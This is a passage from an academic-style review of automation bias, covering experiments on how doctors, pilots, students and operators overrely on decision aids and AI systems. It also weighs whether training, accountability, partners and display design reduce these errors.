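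The experiment with 120 Australian medical students provides more direct evidence, because the prescribing program logged each use of its built-in drug reference. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed the log in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. They left out the scenarios with interruptions, so their totals differ slightly from those of the main experiment.

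| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Student opened the reference entry for the unsafe medicine | 113 (47.1%) | 106 (44.2%) | 37 (15.4%) |
| Missed the error after opening the entry | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Missed the error without opening the entry | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

When the program failed to warn about an unsafe medicine, students looked that medicine up only a third as often as they did without alerts, and they caught 55 errors instead of 127. Most of this drop came from students not opening the medicine's reference entry, since errors caught with the entry open fell from 73 to 20. But errors caught without opening it also fell, from 54 to 35, even though many more students were now working without it. The alerts therefore seem to have made students rely less on both their own knowledge and the reference.

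The students also spent less time reading the reference when they had alerts. In scenarios where they opened at least one entry, they spent an estimated 34% of their time on the reference without alerts, 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. Those who missed an error had spent a slightly smaller share of their time on the reference than those who did not (24.7% against 28.4%). Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused the errors. Because every student worked under all three conditions, the experiment shows that the alerts reduced checking. It is less certain that reduced checking caused the errors, since the students chose whether to look, and a careless student might both skip the reference and overlook the problem.

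The alerts seem to have redirected the students' checking towards the flagged medicines and away from the others. The students looked up the unsafe medicine in 44% of scenarios when the program correctly flagged it, and a safe medicine in 49% of scenarios when the program wrongly flagged it. They looked up an unsafe medicine that had no alert only 15% of the time. Effort alone does not explain this difference, because opening an entry took the same effort in every case.

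With eight medicines to prescribe instead of three, students spent a smaller share of their time on the reference (19.5% against 33.6%), but they were still about as likely to open the relevant entry. The students had no time limit or other work, so the effort of checking may matter more to doctors on a busy ward than it did in this experiment.

Extra work can also discourage people from correcting errors. *Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Because the extra step came after the checking, some participants may have noticed an error and let it pass, or looked less carefully because finding one would mean more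 work.

### Conflicting evidence in plain view

Skitka tried to find out whether people who follow wrong instructions don't look at the contrary evidence or look at it and discount it. She gave students written scenarios that included both sources of information, so that nobody could miss either one. In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a two-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, as Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and whether an airport was near or far away.

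Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students followed the computer about half the time. They usually chose whichever source was more reliable. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear power station gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Because students who had both sources in view showed no general preference for the computer, Skitka concluded that the students in her simulated flights had probably acted without checking the gauges.

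The conclusion is reasonable, but the scenarios were much easier than flying. Students read each source's reliability as a percentage and could take their time. A pilot isn't given those percentages and has to interpret a gauge while an alarm is sounding. The averages also hide differences between students. In the aircraft scenario, the scores clustered around −0.33 and 0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer. Those who leaned towards the computer tended to be more closed-minded, but the correlation was only 0.26, so closed-mindedness accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores.

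Students showed a different bias in the car and power station scenarios, where one source recommended action and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. They preferred to act, whichever source recommended it. They followed the computer in about 68% of their choices when only the computer recommended shutting down the reactor, and the gauges in about 69% when only the gauges indicated a shutdown. The preference was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity, and it disappeared in the car scenario when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous neighbourhood.

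This matters for interpreting commission errors, because an alarm almost always calls for action. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine after a false fire message may be taking what seems the safer course rather than deferring to a computer. Most experiments cannot separate these two explanations, since the faulty aid prompts people to act and the correct response is often to do nothing.

The prescribing experiment provides some evidence against Skitka's view that people simply fail to look. Students opened the reference entry for a wrongly flagged medicine in 111 scenarios, and in 51 of them (46%) they still left the medicine out. Without alerts, students in the main experiment left out a safe medicine in 7.4% of scenarios. Those who opened the entry and still left the medicine out may have skimmed the entry, found a warning in it that seemed to support the alert, or decided that omitting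 a doubtful medicine was safer.

Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Manzey and his colleagues, who observed it in a different experiment, suggest that people who rely on a system think less about the information they look at. An earlier analysis of the prescribing experiment, published in 2018, supports this for omission errors. Students who missed errors had a lower cognitive load (they put less mental effort into the task) than students who caught them. The analysis found no such difference for commission errors.

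However, Lyell and colleagues also found that students often missed errors when the program gave no alerts. After opening the right entry, students missed 35% of errors without alerts and 46% with incorrect alerts, but the second figure comes from only 37 scenarios, so the difference could be due to chance. Much of the failure to notice errors in an open entry was ordinary difficulty in spotting a prescribing error. The evidence as a whole suggests that users miss unflagged problems mainly because they do not look. When they obey a false alarm, they have often seen the contrary information and may be acting out of either caution or trust in the system.

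### Trust and self-confidence

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray described how people choose between a system's answer and their own by weighing trust in the automation against self-confidence. People tend to use the automation when they trust it more than themselves, and to work by hand otherwise. Some of Goddard's doctors may have followed a program they called unreliable because they trusted themselves even less. An expert may reject a program even when both the expert and a less confident doctor would do better to follow it.

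People who weigh a system's ability against their own will follow too much of its advice if they overestimate the system or underestimate themselves. Telling them how accurate the system is can correct only the first mistake.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and later with an AI system's estimate. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the system, but higher confidence while using the system went with more reliance on it. One explanation is that agreeing with the system made people more confident, rather than confidence making them rely on it. If so, a hospital that asks doctors how confident they are only after they have seen the system's advice could mistake agreement with the system for independent confidence.

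In *Bias in the Loop*, participants' attitudes to AI, reported a week earlier, predicted their performance better than any demographic factor. Sceptics found more of the errors, and people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. General attitudes seem to have mattered more than early experience with the system, since it made no meaningful difference whether the suggestions in the first three tables were all correct or all contained errors. But three tables may be too few to change anyone's mind, and these participants were not experts working with a familiar tool.

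Trust cannot explain every failure to check. The students in Skitka's simulated flights knew the gauges were right, so they would have followed the gauges if they had compared them with the aid. The trade-off describes how people choose between two answers, but many of these students apparently had only the aid's answer because they never checked the gauges.

### Why rare failures go unnoticed

The more reliable a system is, the less a user gains from each check. A user who checks every case will find about one error in 10 checks if the system is right 90% of the time, one in 100 if it is right 99% of the time, and one in 1,000 at 99.9%. A user with other work to do has good reason to check the more reliable system less often, and will then catch a smaller share of its errors. The user also gets little practice in recognising errors when they are rare. Lyell and colleagues cite research by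 Bailey and Scerbo showing that highly reliable automation makes automation bias more common.

A more reliable system can be safer overall even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose that users catch half the errors of a system that is right 90% of the time, but only a tenth of the errors of one that is right 99% of the time. In 1,000 cases, users would miss 50 errors from the first system and 9 from the second. Even if the second group never checked anything, they would miss only 10. The more reliable system would do more harm only if the errors its users missed were much more serious, or if people started using it for cases they would previously have handled more carefully.

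A system can also be so unreliable that people would do better without it. Researchers often put this threshold at about 70% reliability. The figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who collected 35 results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic automation. They compared people's performance with and without the automation and found that its benefit shrank as reliability fell, reaching zero at about 70%. Wickens and Colcombe, also in 2007, cite that synthesis and an earlier study but put the threshold at around 75%.

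These figures are averages over particular laboratory tasks, and the threshold depends on how well people do without the aid. Goddard's doctors improved with a program that was right exactly 70% of the time because they were right only 50% of the time on their own. Skitka's students almost never missed an event without the aid, and the rough calculation from her results suggests it would have stopped helping them at a reliability of about 80%.

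Users adjust how much they rely on a system to its reliability, but not enough when the system is poor or very good. They rely less on a system as it gets worse, but Wickens and Colcombe note that people may continue to depend on one below the threshold, where they would do better to ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe also note that people who use a system more reliable than themselves improve, but not as much as they would by following it every time.

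### Misses and false alarms

Designers make alerts more sensitive to avoid missing emergencies, but users who find that a system rarely misses a problem will reasonably stop watching for themselves. They are then unlikely to catch the few emergencies that the alert still misses. The false alarms also make them slower to respond to true ones. Wickens and Colcombe mention conflict alerts in air traffic control that may be false more than half the time. They also suggest that a delayed response is not always bad, since it gives the pilot more time to see whether two aircraft are really on a collision course.

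In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, 68 participants monitored simulated drones with systems whose false alarms and misses were equally noticeable. Both kinds of error reduced trust by a similar amount, but participants complied more with alerts from the system that tended to miss problems and relied more on silence from the system that tended to give false alarms. People therefore seem to learn which kind of error a system makes and adjust to it, which a general measure of trust does not capture.

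### Experience, workload and time pressure

If users stop checking because they lack knowledge or time, experience should help and pressure should hurt. The results are mixed on both.

In Dratsch's experiment, experienced radiologists were less swayed by wrong ratings than their juniors. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the system, and they cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when a program's answer differed from theirs. But Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices. These findings can all be true if experience in medicine and experience with a system have different effects. A doctor who knows the subject can recognise a wrong answer, but people who have long used a dependable program learn that checking is usually unnecessary.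 Many senior doctors have both kinds of experience, which may be one reason the studies disagree.

The findings on workload conflict. In monitoring research, people seem to become complacent only when they have competing tasks. In the prescribing experiment, extra demands did not increase overreliance errors, and the students who missed problems had lower cognitive load. Lyell and Coiera had suggested in a review that reducing load might reduce automation bias, but the later experiment makes that doubtful for prescribing. Low load can mean that the task was easy or that the person was not trying, and a design that makes work feel effortless could encourage people not to try.

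The pathology study tested time pressure. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with the AI system's estimates. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The system improved accuracy overall, but about 7% of cases (which would be about 39 of the 560 aided estimates) were negative consultations, close to the 6% to 11% that Goddard found in earlier medical studies.

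Negative consultations were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were less accurate. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this to how much weight the experts gave the system's advice. The experts' final estimates depended only slightly more on their own first estimates than on the system's. Under time pressure, they gave the system's estimate more weight, so a bad estimate from the system led to a larger error.

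Rosbach and colleagues describe the influence of the system's estimate as anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. But their result does not show that the pathologists gave the estimate too much weight. They note that it is generally rational to give about half the weight to independent, well-intentioned advice, and that people typically give it only about 30%. By that standard, the pathologists used the system fairly well. The 7% figure is also an uncertain measure of harm, because no control group repeated the estimates without AI.

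Other experiments on time pressure had conflicting results, with some finding more dependence on automation and others less. The task may explain the difference. If following the advice is the quickest way to finish, people in a hurry will follow it more. If they have to read and interpret the advice first, they may find it faster to ignore it and use their own judgment.

### Loss of skill

These explanations all concern people who could have caught the error if they had looked and thought about it. Long use of a system may also make people less able to catch errors. Unlike overreliance, which occurs while people are using the system, this loss of skill becomes apparent when they work without it. A radiologist may rely too much on the software without having lost any skill, and may be right to follow it after losing some.

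Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial process control. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But people lose manual skills they do not practise and find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant can draw on skills they acquired by running it manually, but their successors will not have had that training.

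The most widely discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous), fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

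Overreliance in the usual sense cannot explain the fall, because these examinations had no AI output to rely on. But the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The patients may have been different, although the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The centres also performed far more examinations in the second period (1,382, including those with AI) than in the first (795), so doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

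The results with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations in which they used AI and 22.4% of those without it, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, the rate with AI should have exceeded the original rate. Either the doctors had become so much worse at searching that the software could not make up for it, or something about the patients or the working conditions lowered both rates.

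Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept their ability to recognise an adenoma but got used to searching less actively, because on other days the software drew their attention to suspicious areas. Such a change of habit might reverse sooner than a loss of ability. To tell the two apart, researchers could show the same doctors recorded examinations without AI and ask them to identify the adenomas. Doctors who had only changed their habits should still recognise them when asked to look. A comparison group that had never used the software would show how much of the decline had other causes.

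## Training, accountability and a second person

Organisations often cannot change the software they buy, but they can train the people who use it, make someone accountable for the results or put two people on the task. If users miss errors mainly because they do not check, any of these measures might help. Most tests of these measures took place in simulated cockpits and control rooms, and few found large benefits.

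### Partners, prompts and warnings

Skitka's follow-up experiment with one- and two-person crews tested several remedies at once. It involved 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, and every crew had the fallible aid from her first experiment. Over four simulated flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

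Earlier research suggested that a partner could either help or hurt performance. Two people have two chances to notice a gauge, and people often perform better in company. But they also tend to make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people trying to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

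Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Each crew also received one of three kinds of training. All the students heard the same warning as in the first experiment, that the aid could fail.

| Training | What the students heard | Average commission errors out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 (64%) |
| Verification | They must check every instruction | 3.31 (55%) |
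| Automation bias | They must check every instruction; people tend to rely too much on such aids, and this leads to two kinds of error, which they can avoid | 2.59 (43%) |

Neither the prompt nor a partner reduced commission errors. Crews that learned about automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than crews with normal training, though they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Skitka reports that they also did better than crews told to verify. This is less certain, because a gap of 0.72 errors could easily be due to chance with about 32 crews in each group and large differences between crews. It is therefore unclear how much explaining the bias added to telling crews to verify.

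Nothing reduced omission errors, even though the students who learned about automation bias knew they should keep watching the gauges and the map when the aid was silent. A likely reason for the difference is that a wrong instruction appears on the screen and can remind people of their training, whereas an event the aid misses gives no reminder. The "Verify" prompt had the same weakness, because it appeared only with an instruction.

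The result for partners does not rule out a small benefit. Suppose a student alone misses 1.85 of six events, the average for all crews, and two partners watch independently. Both would then miss the same event about 10% of the time, or 0.6 of six events. The experiment was large enough to detect a drop from 1.85 missed events to 0.6, but it could easily have failed to detect a drop of half an event. The partners also shared a screen and saw the same messages from the aid. Two radiologists who each read a mammogram before comparing opinions would be more independent, so this experiment is weak evidence about how well they would do.

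*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the journal article on the crew experiment, also reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A 1998 conference abstract reports that the training reduced omission errors, but the abstract is probably wrong because the journal article and the detailed NASA report agree.

Mosier et al. (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, tested crews of professional pilots in a parallel simulation and found that neither the training nor the prompts had an effect. The best predictors of how a crew performed were its performance on a control flight and the importance of the event. Mosier et al. also found that automation bias persisted in crews, but Skitka notes that their simulation had no pilots flying alone, so they could compare the crews only with pilots from earlier research.

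Professional pilots may already have known what the lesson taught. Even so, the students' improvement is weak evidence that a short lesson would help much in a real workplace. The same caution applies to AI-literacy training for physicians.

### Accountability

Some users may stop checking because they feel that the task is no longer theirs. In Skitka's first experiment, the students who had the aid filled in a questionnaire after their flights. Those who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations are strong for a questionnaire, but they do not show that a weaker sense of responsibility caused the errors, because students who had relied heavily on the aid may have just been describing their own behaviour accurately.

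Researchers have tried to restore that sense of responsibility by making people accountable. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, an obligation to do something, from accountability, a readiness to explain one's actions to somebody else. A doctor who signs off a computer's heart reading is responsible for it but may not expect anyone to ask how they reached the decision.

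Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues tested the effects of accountability on professional pilots in a 1998 study. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Almost all of them shut down an engine because of a false fire message. According to Aviation Today, they had been reminded while preparing for the flights that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. The flights also included events that the automation did not announce, which the pilots could miss.

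Mosier's team told some pilots that they would be accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. When the researchers reexamined the results, they found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report a similar pattern from simulated cockpits with two different groups of participants.

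Feeling accountable may make people check, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The researchers could not tell which, because they compared pilots who already differed in how accountable they felt. An airline that tells its pilots they are accountable may not produce the feeling that was associated with fewer errors.

When explaining their decisions in the 1998 study, some pilots remembered signs that had never appeared but that they would have expected to see. Mosier et al. later found the same false memories of an engine fire in two-person crews, so a colleague's presence did not remove the problem. Accountability depends on people explaining what they did, and a pilot who sincerely remembers seeing other signs of fire can give a convincing account of a bad decision. Investigators therefore need a record of what the instruments showed and, if possible, of what the user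 looked at, like the log in the Australian prescribing experiment.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success with accountability in another experiment, published in 2000. They made participants in a simulated flight accountable either for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants checked the aid more and made fewer omission and commission errors than participants who were not accountable.

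The effect of accountability probably depends on what people are accountable for. People who must justify the accuracy of their decisions have a good reason to check the gauges, while people judged on speed have a reason to skip that step. A hospital that holds its doctors accountable mainly for how many patients they see could therefore encourage overreliance.

The two experiments may also have produced different results because their participants differed. Professional pilots already expect to be held accountable for their flying, so telling them that they are accountable may have little effect. People in a laboratory simulation have less at stake and may need to be told that someone will ask about their decisions. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

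The evidence on accountability is limited. By 2019, Wilkins could find only two published experiments on accountability in work with automation, one of them the 2000 experiment. In both, a researcher was present as an authority figure, and nobody knew how long the effects would last. Wilkins then asked 40 people to play a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures: the resources players shared, their own score and the automated partner's score. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The differences may have had nothing to do with accountability, since people who believe that nobody is recording their results have little reason to try hard.

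In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested instructions more like those an employer might give. They asked 93 people, most of them students, to shortlist five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' profiles.

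One group read that European data protection law required them to check the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). But the dashboard's records showed no significant increase in checking, and they did not choose better applicants.

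Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people may improve when they are responsible for how they decide, but not when they are responsible for the result. This does not fit the evidence well. Their own instruction covered the process, telling people to verify the ratings and explain their reasoning, while the 2000 experiment reduced errors by making people accountable for accuracy, which is a result. They also suggest that everyone in an experiment expects some evaluation, so the control group already felt some responsibility, and this may be a better explanation. Either way, the finding is a warning to organisations that treat a written reminder of legal duties as proof of human oversight.

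### Seeing the system fail

A third group in the hiring experiment read a warning that similar systems had made errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information. For the first job, this group opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the control group. But the dashboard's mistakes were visible in the profiles, not in the transcripts.

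The warned participants did not spend more time checking overall. Their average times beyond the first screen add up to 231 seconds for the first job and 337 for the second, against 310 and 344 for the control group. They did not choose significantly better applicants either, averaging 4.39 correct choices out of five for both jobs, against 4.10 and 4.46. The warning did make them more satisfied with their decisions, which they rated 4.26 on a five-point scale, against 3.72. The task was so easy that no group had much room to improve, and a warning might help more on a harder one.

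Warnings did not prevent overreliance in Skitka's simulated flights or in the prescribing experiment, so several researchers have tried letting trainees experience failures for themselves.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied 24 people who ran a simulated process control system with a computer aid that detected faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. All the participants heard that the aid could fail, but only some received wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate complacency or make them check more when the aid reported no fault.

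In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some trainees to the other kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. They analysed results from 23 engineering students who looked after the air supply of a simulated spacecraft while doing two other small tasks. During training, the aid detected all ten faults for one group but missed two of the ten for the other. The experimenter made sure the second group knew about the misses. In the test, the aid handled the first nine of 14 faults correctly and missed the tenth. It later missed another and misdiagnosed the last.

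| | Warned that the aid could fail | Warned, and saw it miss faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Information checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 items | 19.1 items |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but the difference on the first unannounced fault was statistically significant (P < 0.01). It is the largest reduction in omission errors in any of these experiments. Skitka's lesson about automation bias did not reduce omission errors.

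But the training did not help with wrong diagnoses. At the end of the test, 74% of participants made the wrong repair that the aid recommended, with almost no difference between the groups. The training had taught participants to distrust the aid when it raised no alarm, but not when it recommended a repair. The earlier experiment had shown the reverse, so people seem to learn about each function of a system separately. A hospital that shows trainees only false alarms would leave them unprepared for alarms that fail to sound.

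Checking the readings protected people from the wrong diagnosis, but not completely. Participants who caught it had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who did not. But about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis, three or four people, had first looked at every reading they needed to reject it. Training that only gets people to look at the right readings would not have helped them.

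By the second unannounced fault, the group that had received only a warning was doing almost as well as the other. They seem to have learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training. Training lets people learn this before a real failure, which in a hospital may injure a patient. People may also learn less from failures in real work than in the simulation, where an untreated fault made the spacecraft cabin drift visibly out of its safe range. A doctor may never find out that a heart reading was wrong.

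In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They are right in the sense that no experiment described here prevented it completely. But their conclusion is too pessimistic if it means that training is useless, because experience of missed faults greatly reduced one kind of error.

The benefit may not last. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had already seen a failure. Seeing a failure had a stronger effect than time spent with the aid. This is encouraging, but the experiments with Bahner tested people soon after training. If users stop checking after a long run of correct output, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model implies, the effect of a single session of failures is likely to wear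 off.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest repeating warnings regularly or planting occasional errors in the system and pointing out any that users miss. Planted errors would give users practice and feedback that ordinary work rarely provides. In medicine, someone would have to withdraw each one before it affected a patient. They would also have to be fairly rare. If a system really misses one fault in a thousand, training in which it misses two in ten could make users reject good advice or make needless checks.

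### Doctrine and staffing

Training can do little if the organisation assumes that the computer is right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how a faulty accounting system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The system's users accepted its figures despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong, and even though they implied that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

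Kahn and colleagues also compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify them, pick out threats and launch missiles. Operators can do most of these steps themselves or leave them to the computer. In the most automated mode, both systems fire unless a person stops them. Because the two systems automate much the same work, differences in how people use them may come from the two services' doctrine (their official guidance), training and staffing.

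The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said that training relied on rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgment. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also strengthened operators' confidence in it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units twice misidentified coalition aircraft as threats, and three people died. In some of that year's incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, which required a person to approve the engagement, and the person approved it. Requiring human approval is a weak safeguard if the person has neither the habit nor the training to question the computer.

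The Navy relied more on its crews. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones might malfunction. But the same manual told crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and the aircraft had not given the right electronic reply. Crews who distrust their equipment may therefore still wrongly treat an aircraft as hostile.

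In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* relied too little on their ship's Aegis system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian ships and had received warnings of an attack.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can make overreliance more or less likely through doctrine, training and staffing. The comparison makes this plausible and shows how differently two organisations can use similar technology, but it cannot show how much doctrine contributed to either disaster. The Army expected ballistic missiles, while the *Vincennes* was in a sea battle, so the crews faced different threats and had different amounts of time. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed Patriot's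 displays and software. In addition, the Navy manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so it may not reflect what the crew had learned beforehand.

Accidents also give a one-sided picture of how people use a system. Investigators examined the few occasions when crews fired at the wrong aircraft, but a fair comparison would also need to include how many aircraft each service's crews identified correctly and how often they were right to overrule the computer.

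## Changing what the system shows and when

Changes to doctrine, training and staffing leave the software as it is. Designers can also change where advice appears on the screen, its form, the information that comes with it and when the user sees it. Skitka's "Verify" prompt, which had no effect on errors, was a very small change of this sort, and other designs made larger changes.

Changing what the system shows, or when, could reduce commission errors simply by making people follow less advice, good or bad. A useful change makes people reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more correct advice. Experiments therefore need to measure how often people reject each kind, but many measured only one.

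### Prominence

Goddard concludes from her review that designers can reduce automation bias by making advice less prominent. The main evidence comes from *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, a 2003 study by Berner, Maisiak and colleagues. Berner and colleagues trained 70 internal medicine residents to use the diagnostic program QMR and gave them access to it for two months. Each resident then listed up to 20 possible diagnoses for each of four hard cases, consulted QMR and revised the list. A list counted as right if it included the correct diagnosis. Eight of the 280 case records were incomplete, which left 272.

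| | Right before QMR | Wrong before QMR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after QMR | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong after QMR | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 151 | 121 | 272 |

The 21 negative consultations were 14% of the cases in which the resident was right at first. They slightly outnumbered the 20 corrections, so consulting QMR brought no benefit on average.

Berner and her colleagues also recorded the last QMR screen each resident looked at, and called the correct diagnosis prominent if it was among the first ten on the list. In eight cases, QMR prominently displayed a correct diagnosis that the resident had initially missed, and the resident added it in seven. In the other 113 cases where residents had initially missed the correct diagnosis, they added it 13 times (12%).

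Berner and colleagues tracked the position of the correct diagnosis, not the wrong ones, so their results do not establish Goddard's inference that prominent wrong advice misleads more people. The inference is probably right, but if so, displaying advice less prominently would make people miss good advice as well as bad.

The researchers also did not control where diagnoses appeared on the screen. The correct diagnosis was prominent on about 46 screens (17%), and in about 38 of those cases the resident had already thought of it. Doctors who suspect the right disease probably enter the findings that point to it. The eight residents who got a prominent correct diagnosis without having thought of it may also have been closer to the answer than the others.

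In an experiment by Conejo (1997), which Goddard summarises, aviation students searched for targets on the ground with a display that highlighted the right item, a wrong one or none. Their average score was about 2.6 with a correct highlight, 2.3 with none and 1.4 with a wrong one. A wrong highlight lowered the score about three times as much as a correct one raised it, and Conejo did not consider the gain from correct highlighting significant. Removing the highlights would have lost little in this task, whereas in QMR a correct diagnosis far down the list was almost useless.

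Designers can also make the underlying information more prominent to encourage users to check it. Singh and colleagues (1997) moved a monitoring task from the edge of the screen to the centre, but people monitored it no better. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, some participants saw one overall score for each applicant and others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. Romeo and Conti (2025) report in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that those with the single score spent less time on the first levels of the dashboard but chose applicants equally well.

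### Information in place of commands

A status display shows a pilot what is wrong, while a command display shows what to do about it. A command is quicker to use because the pilot doesn't have to work out the action from the diagnosis, but skipping that step also removes a chance to notice that something doesn't fit.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared status and command displays for aircraft icing. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, call for different responses, and pilots cannot always see the tailplane. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response.

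*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that eight of the approaches involved ice on the wings, eight involved ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The aids were right 70% of the time. Pilots without an aid stalled the aircraft 30% of the time. Those with an aid stalled it 18% of the time when its information was accurate and 89% when it was not.

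These rates suggest that the aids did more harm than good. If 70% of the information was accurate, pilots with an aid would have stalled about 39% of the time overall, compared with 30% without one. The aids would have had to be right about 83% of the time to break even. This is a rough estimate, because it combines both displays and treats all approaches alike. It is still well above the threshold of 70% to 75% that researchers often quote, which shows how much that threshold depends on the harm done by wrong information.

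Both displays helped pilots when they were accurate and left them worse off than with no aid when they were wrong. Wrong information did more damage as a command than as a status report, and more damage when the type of icing was unfamiliar. The status display could still do harm, because a pilot who believes that the ice is on the tailplane when it is on the wings can reason correctly and still choose the wrong response.

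Pilots need more time to act on a status display than on a command. Sarter and Schroeder still prefer the status display for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, add that a command may be better when a pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, even if it is sometimes wrong. The experiment had only nine pilots in each group, so it gives only modest support to either recommendation, but its results agree with Layton's on suggested flight routes.

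### Confidence updated case by case

A pilot who knows that an aid is right 70% of the time still does not know whether it is right in a particular case. Some systems can estimate the probability that each output is correct, which researchers call system confidence. In principle, showing users this estimate lets them follow the system when it is likely to be right and rely on themselves when it is not.

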